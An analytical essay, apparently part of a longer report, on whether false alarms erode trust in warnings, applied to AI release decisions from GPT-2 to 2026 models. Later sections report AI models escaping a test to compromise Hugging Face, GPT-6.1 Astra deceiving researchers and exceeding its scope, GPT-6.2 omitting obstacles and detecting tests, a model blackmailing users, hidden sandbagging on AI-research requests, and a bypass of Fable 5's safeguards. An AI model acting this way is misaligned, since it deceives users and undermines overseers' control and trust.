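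For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people, each within about a month of one of 17 severe-weather events between 2008 and 2010, and asked what they had done. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken any protective action, especially taking shelter. The researchers estimated that a false-alarm ratio 10 percentage points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action.

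The researchers were right to urge caution about this result. Only 11% of the people they tried to reach took part, and the 804 respondents came from just 17 places, so a few unusual ones could account for much of the pattern.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found that among 4,162 adults in 12 south-eastern states, neither the county's false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people said they had acted on a past tornado warning. About 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen next time, though 44% said it would also make them more critical. When no tornado appeared, people mostly reported relief and gratitude, and no more anger than during the warning.

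The respondents described their own behaviour, some of it hypothetical, and may have described it too favourably. Their counties also had rather similar false-alarm ratios. The average was about 87%, and for about 30% of respondents it was 100%. The effect of a few more false alarms is hard to detect when nearly everyone surveyed already lives with frequent ones.

### An experiment with road salt

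In a laboratory, researchers can vary the number of false alarms and keep everything else the same. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, asked students to play the manager of a road maintenance company. On each of 60 winter nights, they could salt the roads for $1,000 of pretend money or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. It pays to salt whenever the chance of freezing is at least 20%, although the temperature stays above freezing on most nights near that threshold.

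A computer program advised the students when to salt, and the researchers varied how cautious it was. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014), the doctoral dissertation on which the paper is based, gives the results for the 354 students whose answers he kept. In the table, a compliance score of 1 means students decided much as they would have without the advice, and a higher score means the advice influenced them. The number of missed freezes is calculated from his other figures.

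| Chance of freezing at which the program advised salting | Nights it advised salting | False alarms | Freezes it missed | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Trust fell as false alarms increased, though only by 0.43 points on a six-point scale. The most alarmist program also had less influence than the two in the middle. But the least alarmist program had no influence on average, even though students said they trusted it most. LeClerc suspected this was because the program had failed to warn of 11 of the 18 freezes.

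Lim and colleagues list this experiment among the research that found no effect. They may have been thinking of a narrower comparison, in which raising the program's threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. That change cut the false-alarm ratio only from 64% to 60%. The cry-wolf effect appeared in the comparison across the whole range of programs.

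Telling students the probability of freezing helped more than reducing false alarms. Students who saw the probability alongside the advice made better decisions and followed the advice more often, and their trust averaged 2.74, compared with 2.49 for those who saw only the advice. This may be because someone told there is a 25% chance of ice has less reason to feel misled if the road stays dry.

In an earlier version of the dissertation's task, however, students who first saw a run of inaccurate forecasts did not regain their trust when the forecasts improved.

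### Why the studies disagree

People do not keep count of false alarms. The south-eastern residents estimated their local false-alarm ratio at 39% on average, less than half the true figure, and their estimates did not correlate with the actual ratios. In the telephone survey, 65% of people rated the frequency of false alarms as 1 or 2 out of 10, although more than half the warnings in most of their counties were false.

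Trainor and colleagues found that the actual false-alarm ratio predicted behaviour but the perceived ratio did not, which makes the cry-wolf effect harder to explain. Perhaps people learn from uneventful warnings without keeping an accurate count, or perhaps the ratio reflects some other difference between the counties. Lim and colleagues found that people who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to take protective action. This could be because people who shelter are more likely to notice when nothing happens.

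Forecasters and the public may also disagree about what counts as a false alarm. *False alarms and close calls*, a 2007 paper that questions the conventional account of the cry-wolf effect, argues that the official figures combine near misses with real mistakes. If a tornado hits the next town, a resident may feel lucky to have been warned. Hurricanes Bertha and Fran were close calls for South Carolina, where they brought damaging winds despite coming ashore further north.

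It may also help if people understand why a warning didn't come true. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning that didn't come true, and 35% described a warning that nobody should have given. Some of the second group thought that forecasters had lied to them. The Weather Service does not usually tell the public that a tornado warning was false, or why. LeClerc cites research on alarms in cars that links tolerance of false alarms to recognising what set them off. But Trainor and colleagues found that people's definition of a false alarm did not predict whether they took protective action, so there is little evidence that explanations change behaviour.

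The weather studies don't show a clear pattern in how the burden of responding affects people's reactions to later warnings, though it seems an obvious influence. Sheltering from a tornado is usually brief, but the time adds up nationally. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, time worth $2.7 billion annually. Evacuating for a hurricane is a much greater burden on each household. Hilton Head has only one road off the island, and the evacuation for Hurricane Bertha caused a long traffic jam there.

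People should therefore resent a needless evacuation more than a needless trip to the basement. Yet Dow found little sign of a cry-wolf effect, while some of the tornado studies found one. Repetition may explain the difference, since South Carolina had two false alarms in one season, while the counties in Lim's surveys averaged about 13 tornado warnings in five years. None of these studies varied the burden of responding while holding the number of false alarms constant, so the importance of that burden remains a guess.

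Survey evidence is mixed on whether false alarms make people less likely to act on later warnings. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023), a briefing for people who plan warnings, concludes that warnings with a high false-alarm ratio become less effective at prompting action over time, which is a sensible assumption for planners. The evidence that false alarms reduce trust is somewhat more consistent. Lim's team summarises 2015 research by Ripberger and colleagues, which found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered trust in the National Weather Service, and that people who had lost trust were less inclined to respond to future warnings, though only in hypothetical cases.

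### How far should one miss move a careful listener?

These studies measure how people react to false alarms, which may differ from how they should react. A simple calculation with hypothetical numbers gives a rough idea of how strong the reaction should be.

Suppose a listener thinks a warner is equally likely to be good or poor. Harm follows 30% of a good warner's alarms and 5% of a poor one's. Both are usually wrong, so one false alarm is only weak evidence that the warner is poor. A good warner's alarms are false 70% of the time and a poor one's 95%, so after one false alarm the chance that the warner is good is 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.95), or 42%. After five in a row it is 18%.

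A correct warning should count for much more than a miss. One hit at the start would raise the chance that the warner is good from 50% to 86%. Even after five misses, a single hit would bring it back up to 57%. A listener who gives up on the warner after the first miss is overreacting, though their confidence should have fallen by the fifth.

How much a false alarm should count against a warner also depends on how confident the warner was. If a warner had a 50% chance of being a good one, and good warners were right 90% of the time, one false alarm would cut that chance to about 10%. If good warners were right only 3% of the time and poor ones 0.5%, the chance would fall only to 49%.

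OpenAI's February post was hesitant and gave no probability of misuse, so people who had read it had little reason to think much worse of OpenAI when no serious misuse appeared. People who knew only the "too dangerous to release" headlines had heard a more confident claim and could reasonably feel more misled. The headlines therefore probably made the decision more damaging to OpenAI's credibility.

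### Should warners have to be right?

Katja Grace, who researches risks from AI, argues on her blog worldspiritsockpuppet that people are too afraid of false alarms. Warnings are usually about very bad events, so they are worth giving even when the event is unlikely. Most warnings about unlikely events will be false alarms, even if the warner has judged the risk correctly. Grace calculates that if losing a flock to a wolf is a hundred times worse than answering a false alarm, it is worth answering as many as 99 false alarms to prevent the loss.

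Grace's calculation depends on the villagers still coming after the 99th false alarm. If each false alarm makes them a little less likely to respond, fewer are justified. The weather research suggests that this effect exists but is usually modest, which supports her general point better than her exact number.

Grace also points out that the boy in the fable was lying. People now say someone cried wolf if they openly worried about something that turned out fine. Several people had asked her whether AI safety researchers had cried wolf over an earlier GPT model, and she had been tempted to deny it. But she came to think that a denial implies that even one unfulfilled warning is shameful. If people with real concerns accept that standard, they may wait to speak until the danger is undeniable.

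Grace proposes collecting the predictions of a person or movement over time and scoring them. Otherwise, an alarmist could excuse an endless series of false alarms by saying that each danger had been unlikely.

Forecasters often grade predictions with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. If a warner gives each of 20 dangers a 10% chance and two of them happen, the warner scores 0.09. Someone who exaggerated and said 50% every time would score 0.25.

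A third person who dismissed every danger and said 0% would score 0.10, almost as good as the warner who got the odds right. When the dangers are rare, an exaggerator is found out much sooner under this kind of scoring than someone who is complacent. A logarithmic score would better separate the dismissive person from the accurate warner, because it gives an infinitely bad mark to anyone who says 0% for an event that then happens.

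Neither method works on a warning without probabilities and dates, such as OpenAI's list of four misuses.

### What carries over to a warning like OpenAI's?

The experiment with probabilities probably has the most practical lesson for AI developers. Telling people how likely a danger is should help them judge a false alarm fairly. But the students in LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment saw reliable probabilities calculated from real forecasts, and nobody in 2019 had comparable data on the misuse of language models. An AI developer would have to estimate the probability by judgement, which the public would have more reason to doubt.

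The findings about repeated warnings are much less relevant to GPT-2, because a single warning has no meaningful false-alarm ratio. Some of the closest evidence comes from Hawaii, where the authorities mistakenly announced an incoming ballistic missile in 2018. Researchers at UC Irvine reported in 2019 that many people stayed anxious for days after learning that the alarm was false. This suggests one false alarm can leave a strong impression, but the researchers did not measure whether people would obey the next alert.

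The town of Carnation has had a series of false alarms from dam sirens. One resident said in Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* that if the siren sounded again, she would feel a rush of panic but wait and try to find out whether it was real. Her response is sensible if she can check quickly. In February 2019, nobody outside OpenAI could independently check the full GPT-2 the way South Carolinians could follow a hurricane on television.

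A tornado warning also expires within hours, and sheltering doesn't stop the tornado, so people can soon tell whether the warning was false. But people can argue for years about whether an AI warning was false, as they have about GPT-2, because the harm may come late or a precaution may have prevented it.

The warner's motives also matter more with AI than with weather. Unlike the National Weather Service, an AI developer sells what it warns about, and it can gain attention and money by describing its product as dangerously powerful. If a developer would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, a listener learns nothing from it, even if the developer has never raised a false alarm. A warning deserves more weight if the developer gives something up to issue it, because the developer is then less likely to be doing it for show.

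Finally, Americans get their official tornado warnings from one service, while warnings about AI come from rival companies, academics and campaigners. Grace thinks some people keep quiet for fear that one false alarm will damage the credibility of everyone who worries about AI. The weather studies did not test whether people trust one source less after another gives a false alarm. A careful listener would do so only to the extent that both sources rely on the same evidence or judge it in the same way.

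## What happened when developers withheld models again in 2026?

Between 2020 and 2025, AI developers mostly tested their models, added safeguards and released them, or sold access without releasing the weights. In 2026 two of them began withholding again. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations, because it was unusually good at breaking into computer systems. In September OpenAI blocked the riskiest cyber features of GPT-6 Astra, and later that month it cancelled the release of an update, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably followed its instructions. The warnings about cyberattacks came with far better evidence than OpenAI had offered for GPT-2. Even so, both companies released new models of the same class to the public within about nine weeks.

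### Release practice from 2020 to 2025

Staged release did not catch on, according to *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, an article on the AI news site The Decoder. Developers preferred to make a model safer and then ship it. Before a launch, they had people try to make the model misbehave, a practice called red teaming, and trained it to refuse harmful requests. They also published system cards, which describe a model's abilities, test results and known faults. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 and launched ChatGPT as a public product, while Meta let people download its LLaMA models.

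A developer that keeps a model on its own servers, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, has less reason to withhold it altogether if it trusts its safeguards. Anthropic did not trust its own safeguards when it announced Mythos.

### What did Anthropic claim about Mythos?

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees including Clark, announced Mythos Preview on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company claimed that AI models could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker can use) and writing exploits (programs that use them). It expected similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

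Anthropic had already tried Mythos Preview on real software and said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company described three that maintainers had since fixed. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

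Describing the unfixed flaws would have helped attackers, so for many of the flaws Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of the description, a short code that anyone with the description can compute but that doesn't reveal what it says. Once Anthropic publishes the description, outsiders can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had the same description in April. This makes it hard to invent a discovery afterwards, but no one can check until the flaw is fixed.

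The biggest improvement was in writing exploits. The Decoder reports a test on flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, in which Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic ran the test itself, but the test measured the harmful ability directly, which OpenAI had not done before announcing GPT-2 in February 2019.

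Anthropic opened the model to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay.

Even a few months' delay is useful for Mythos, because a software company that gets the model early can fix a flaw before attackers find it. EFF's objection to the GPT-2 delay, that no one could fix the public's vulnerability to fake news, therefore doesn't apply.

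Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it wanted to release models of the same class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous output. It intended to try those safeguards on a less capable model first. It also promised a public report within 90 days. This plan was clearer than OpenAI's in February 2019, but Anthropic did not say how well the safeguards had to work.

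### Did outside tests support the claims?

The best independent evidence came from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested Mythos Preview within about a week of the announcement. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, the model had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

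The harder test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

AISI had told the model to attack and given it access to the network. The simulation had no defenders, and AISI did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least some small, weakly defended systems on its own, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed a second simulation, called Cooling Tower.

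Willison (2026) thought these results backed up Anthropic's claims, but Tom Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit, thought it was still unclear whether Mythos was a fundamental threat. Both readings are reasonable, because Willison was considering how good the model was at finding flaws and Quinn was considering how much damage it could do to a competent defender.

AISI published stronger results in May, about a month after its first ones. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the company network in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten.

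OpenAI soon had a model with strong cyber abilities too. AISI had estimated in February 2026 that the cyber abilities of AI models were doubling every 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that both Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did substantially better than that trend predicted. It was unclear whether their results were the start of a faster trend or a single jump.

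Some maintainers of widely used software had noticed AI-written reports of security flaws improve before the announcement. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux operating system, told reporters that these reports used to be obviously wrong, but that "something happened a month ago, and the world switched." His account supports Anthropic's warning about AI in general, but it is weaker evidence that Mythos was special, since most of the people sending him reports presumably used other models.

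Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, made that criticism more strongly in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He called the project a fantastic public relations move and said it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He also found it suspicious that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and he objected that Anthropic would not release the details.

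He was responding to figures that the company published on 22 May in *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Anthropic and its partners had by then found more than ten thousand flaws that they rated as high or critical in severity. In a separate search of over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, Mythos Preview had reported 6,202 more. Six independent security firms, with some help from Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of these open-source flaws:

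| Result of the check | Number | Share of those checked |
|---|---|---|
| Real flaw | 1,587 | 90.6% |
| Real flaw of high or critical severity | 1,094 | 62.4% |

Most of the flaws the model reported were real, but more than a third of the reports did not deserve the severity rating it gave them. Discounting the 6,202 at the same rate, as Anthropic did, leaves about 3,900. The firms did not check the flaws that partners reported in their own software.

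Schneier was right about the patches. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws in open-source software, and they had fixed 75. Anthropic explained that security researchers normally keep a flaw secret for up to 90 days, and most of that time had not passed. It also said that many maintainers are volunteers and that some had asked it to send reports more slowly. These reasons are plausible, but the low number still matters because finding a flaw doesn't protect users until someone fixes it.

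His claim that other models were just as good is harder to accept. AISI had measured a clear lead for Mythos Preview over Opus 4.6 in carrying out an attack. Anthropic also reported that Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. But Anthropic acknowledged that many public models could already find large numbers of flaws. The evidence that Mythos Preview had an unusual ability is therefore stronger for exploiting flaws than for finding them.

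### From restricted access to public release

In the May update, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. On 2 June it extended access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later, 18 days after the May update, it released Claude Fable 5, which it described as a Mythos-class model "made safe for general use".

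Anthropic released a new model in two versions. It gave the public Fable 5, which blocked requests in high-risk areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and gave trusted partners Mythos 5, which lacked some of those blocks. When a member of the public made a blocked request, a weaker model answered instead, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

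The blocks relied on classifiers, smaller AI programs that check requests and answers for signs of a cyberattack. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through. It said it had doubled the staff working on these safeguards in the month before the launch. The added staff may explain how Anthropic changed its assessment so quickly, though the company itself decided when the safeguards were good enough.

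Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that the public release came less than three months after Anthropic had called all existing safeguards insufficient. A photo caption published with Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, in Fortune, said the company had "initially deemed the model too dangerous to release". Neither Anthropic's April announcement nor OpenAI's 2019 post contained that phrase. It is a fairer summary of Anthropic's position than of OpenAI's, because Anthropic had said plainly that it was keeping such models from the public until it could prevent severe harm.

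In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of AI companies' claims, took the release as proof that the warning had been hype. He compared the affair with GPT-2 and noted that Anthropic's valuation had risen and the world had not ended. The absence of a disaster is weak evidence about the danger, because only selected organisations had the model for those two months. The release also did not contradict the warning in the way he suggested, because the public never received the unrestricted model that Anthropic had warned about. His point about the valuation is more reasonable.

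Anthropic also gave people a new reason to distrust its restrictions. It had disclosed in the system card that the new model would recognise requests for help developing advanced language models and give less effective answers without telling the user. People could easily mistake a hidden limit on AI research for an attempt to hold back competitors. Willison (2026) reported on 11 June that, after an outcry, the company had apologised and promised to make these limits visible.

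The next day the American government restricted the model too. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the Department of Commerce responded with an export-control order barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

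In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that the danger had been small because several less capable models could find the same flaws and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It reported that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Its new classifier blocked Amazon's technique over 99% of the time but also interrupted ordinary programming work more often.

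If Anthropic's tests were right, the government had shut down a model for nearly three weeks over help that people could get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so. The government lifted the order, which is consistent with Anthropic's account, but a simpler explanation is that it was satisfied once the company had fixed the problem.

By October Anthropic had made access for defenders more routine. It announced three levels of access for security professionals who could show they qualified. These levels came with fewer blocks on its most capable models, including an updated Mythos. The original Glasswing organisations moved into one of them.

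### OpenAI's two decisions about Astra

OpenAI had its own reasons for caution after some of its models broke out of a test in July and compromised systems at Hugging Face, by then a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI slowed development of new models in August, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*, and released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

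Horne (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* that the model was the first from OpenAI to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own risk rating system. Astra scored 100% on a test of exploiting known flaws, against 78.5% for OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra*, it also found two previously unknown flaws during testing, which OpenAI reported to the software's makers.

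OpenAI restricted these abilities but did not withhold the model. A limited set of organisations got access first, and paying customers were to follow within days. The public version refused advanced security tasks such as writing a working exploit. The Bulgarian newspaper Стандарт reports in *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса* that OpenAI planned to relax the limits gradually for vetted security professionals through a programme called Daybreak.

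OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also described a test based on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI gave models a difficult or impossible task and recorded whether they went beyond the target they had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model, meaning the one that best followed its users' intentions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes evaluations of the model's alignment by two outside groups, AISI and Apollo Research.

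Less than four weeks later, OpenAI cancelled the next version because of similar problems. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model had not met safety standards. In its milder public explanation, OpenAI said the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

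Outsiders could not test the unreleased model, so they had to rely on OpenAI's explanation and the newspapers' sources. There is still some reason to believe the warning. GPT-2 and Mythos sounded impressive partly because their developers worried that the models were too capable. By contrast, OpenAI was admitting that GPT-6.1 Astra had faults, and it gave up a planned October launch while competing closely with Anthropic. A company seeking publicity would probably have chosen a problem that made its model look better.

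OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. The company had also paused training of its most capable models and had recently resumed it after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

GPT-6.2 was better at attacking software than GPT-6 Astra. In an OpenAI test on recently disclosed browser flaws, it succeeded in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Irregular, an outside security firm, found that GPT-6.2 could discover and exploit unknown flaws in widely used systems but could not break into any fully protected target. OpenAI tightened its restrictions and admitted that they made the model less useful than Astra even for permitted security work.

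It is less clear that OpenAI had solved the problem that stopped GPT-6.1. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the system card, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out obstacles it had met when reporting on its work. The way GPT-6.1 reported its work was one of OpenAI's two stated reasons for withholding it. The new model may have been much better than GPT-6.1, but in this respect it was still worse than GPT-6 Astra, which customers already had.

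The system card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when someone was testing it. That makes good results harder to trust, because a model may behave better in a test than in ordinary use. Mowshowitz thought similar scores therefore meant OpenAI was doing worse than before.

### How do these cases compare with GPT-2?

| | GPT-2 (February 2019) | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) |
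|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Fake news, impersonation, abusive posts, spam | Attacks on software | Attacks on software | A model that exceeds its instructions and misleads its users |
| Evidence at announcement | Writing samples and language tests, but no test of misuse | Real flaws, some already fixed, and tests of exploits | Tests of exploits, two newly found flaws | A short explanation and press reports of internal tests |
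| Outside checks | Academic partners, over the next nine months | AISI within about a week, security firms by May | AISI and Apollo Research on alignment | None known |
| Ease of replication | Two students published a near-equal copy after six months | Hard for outsiders, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also beat AISI's trend by May | Hard for outsiders, but Anthropic already had a strong rival model | Matters little, because the fault was in this model |
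| Later events | Full release after nine months, little known misuse of GPT-2 itself | Public model with cyber blocks after nine weeks, then a government order that halted it for nearly three weeks | More capable successor in November, with tighter limits | Replacement after seven weeks, with some reporting problems remaining |

The GPT-2 and Mythos cases differ most in their evidence, because Anthropic could point to software flaws that maintainers had confirmed and repaired. AISI's tests also make it hard to argue that Mythos had no dangerous ability, though a sceptic could still dispute how many serious flaws there were or how the model would perform against a well-defended network.

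Replication limited the effect of both precautions, although only a few wealthy companies could build something like Mythos. Those companies were moving quickly, and Anthropic expected several to catch up soon. Withholding Mythos could therefore give defenders only a short head start, and slow patching used up much of it.

The case for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra depended much less on what rivals did. If another company had released an equally capable model in October, cyberattackers might have gained a new tool, but OpenAI's customers would still have been better off without an assistant that exceeded its instructions. A developer can fix or withhold a faulty product on its own, whereas in 2019 OpenAI needed cooperation from others and never had enough of it.

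## Has the GPT-2 episode made later AI warnings less believed?

Critics often cite GPT-2 when they dismiss a new warning about AI, but there is little evidence that the episode has made people less likely to believe such warnings. Governments and software companies acted quickly on the warnings of 2026. Even an American official who had long accused Anthropic of scaremongering told companies to take the warning about Mythos seriously. It is plausible that the GPT-2 episode damaged credibility, but no public poll or experiment seems to have isolated its effect on trust.

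### How critics use the case

Casado (2024), in *a16z partner Martin Casado*, used GPT-2 to argue against new regulation. Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was writing a few months after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill. He wanted lawmakers to regulate only AI's "marginal risk", the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems, and only once researchers understood that risk. He gave GPT-2 as one example of an unrealistic fear, writing that many people had called it too dangerous to release, yet far more powerful models had been in use for years with "minimal effects on the threat landscape".

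Casado's demand for evidence is reasonable. By that standard, the Mythos warning deserved much more attention than OpenAI's warning about GPT-2, because Anthropic had measured how much danger its new model added.

Gary Marcus focused more on motives. In his June 2026 post about Mythos, he noted that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark had co-written OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement before they moved to Anthropic. He accused them of using the same tactic, "Scare, hype, release," for seven years.

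The investor Chamath Palihapitiya made a similar comparison in April on the All-In podcast, according to the transcript in StationLM's *Anthropic's $30B Ramp, Mythos Doomsday, OpenClaw Ankled, Iran War Ceasefire, Israel's Influence* (2026). He called the Mythos announcement "mostly theater" and said OpenAI had done the same with GPT-2 when Dario Amodei worked there. He reportedly added that there was no choice but to take the warning seriously anyway.

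Others had thought of GPT-2 even sooner. The day after Anthropic announced Mythos, surprisetalk (2026) reposted an old Slate article on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, under the title *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release*. One reader there found years of overhyped models funny and tiresome, but loved using OpenAI's coding tool.

### The argument in four steps

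These comments add up to an argument like this:

1. The same people warned us about GPT-2.
2. Nothing bad happened.
3. The warning brought them a lot of attention.
4. So their new warning is marketing too.

Some of the same people were involved, though Anthropic did not exist in 2019. Critics tend to exaggerate what those people said about GPT-2. Palihapitiya remembered it as a model that "was supposed to be the end of days", but OpenAI worried about spam, impersonation and fake news, and said it was unsure of its decision. Sympathetic writers exaggerate too. Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic’s new AI model?* advised readers not to dismiss Amodei's warnings, but began by saying that OpenAI had declared GPT-2 too dangerous to release.

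*AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, an April 2026 column in The Straits Times, said that GPT-2's release had no effect beyond stirring more intrigue about OpenAI's work. That is nearly right about GPT-2 itself but wrong about language models in general, since the misuses came later. The near absence of harm from GPT-2 is therefore better evidence that the warning was badly timed than that it was made up.

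The critics' strongest argument is that warnings attract attention. The column noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had more to gain from an impressive model than OpenAI did as a non-profit in 2019. It also cited research going back to the 1940s which found that admitting an argument's weaknesses can make it more persuasive, especially to educated or sceptical audiences. A company that volunteers information about the dangers of its product may seem more honest about everything else.

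Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) gives a more recent reason for suspicion. It says OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 included an alarming story about the model but left out the human prompts and interventions. Companies publish these cards voluntarily, and the article suggests they make their products sound frightening because this is better advertising than any they could buy. If the card did omit those details, it is better evidence of exaggeration than the GPT-2 announcement, in which OpenAI admitted many of the model's faults.

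But gaining attention doesn't prove that a company was seeking it, and critics disagree about what the companies want it for. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, believes Anthropic is frightening the government into passing strict rules that only Anthropic could easily follow, which would shut out its competitors. In a BBC article, a version of which appeared on a Bulgarian news site, some critics said nearly the opposite, that fear encourages regulators to stand aside because it makes the companies look like the only ones able to build AI responsibly.

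Different companies may have different aims, so both theories could be right about someone. But if people can explain the same warning as a bid for either more regulation or less, they need other evidence to establish the motive. The BBC article also reported that Sam Altman, chief executive of Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, had accused Anthropic of marketing through fear. Altman has given plenty of dire warnings himself. According to the same article, OpenAI has since conceded that its fears about GPT-2 were unfounded.

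### A warning can be good publicity and still be true

The argument doesn't follow, because a company can profit from a correct warning. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, published on the day of the announcement, Willison (2026) wrote that calling a model too dangerous to release was "a great way to build buzz", but he expected that Anthropic's caution was warranted this time.

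Willison checked the claim about the 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. He found a matching fix, dated 25 March, in OpenBSD's public list, and saw in the version history that the surrounding code was up to 27 years old. This confirmed only one of the thousands of flaws that Anthropic claimed, and another model might have found it too. Still, Willison did not have to take Anthropic's word for that flaw, and he also had testimony from maintainers of widely used software. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, said he was spending hours a day on AI-assisted security reports, many of them really good.

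*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, said Anthropic's approach came from "OpenAI's early playbook" and had elements of a publicity stunt, though the caution might be justified. It also pointed out that Anthropic had little to lose by creating a buzz while its model was ahead of the competition.

On the same podcast as Palihapitiya, Sacks took the Mythos warning seriously despite his doubts about Anthropic's earlier ones. He said the company was very good at releasing products and at scaring people, and cited a 2025 study in which one of its models had blackmailed users in a test. Sacks claimed that the researchers had prompted the model more than 200 times to get that result, and said he had seen no such blackmail in real life since. He asked whether Anthropic was crying wolf again, but decided that the Mythos warning was "more on the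 real side" because a model that gets better at writing code should also get better at finding mistakes in it. He urged every company with a lot of software to spend the next few months looking for flaws and fixing them.

Sacks shows that someone can distrust a company and still believe its warning. He thought Anthropic had a record of false alarms, but this warning made sense to him on technical grounds. In August he was still repeating his accusations about the company and regulation.

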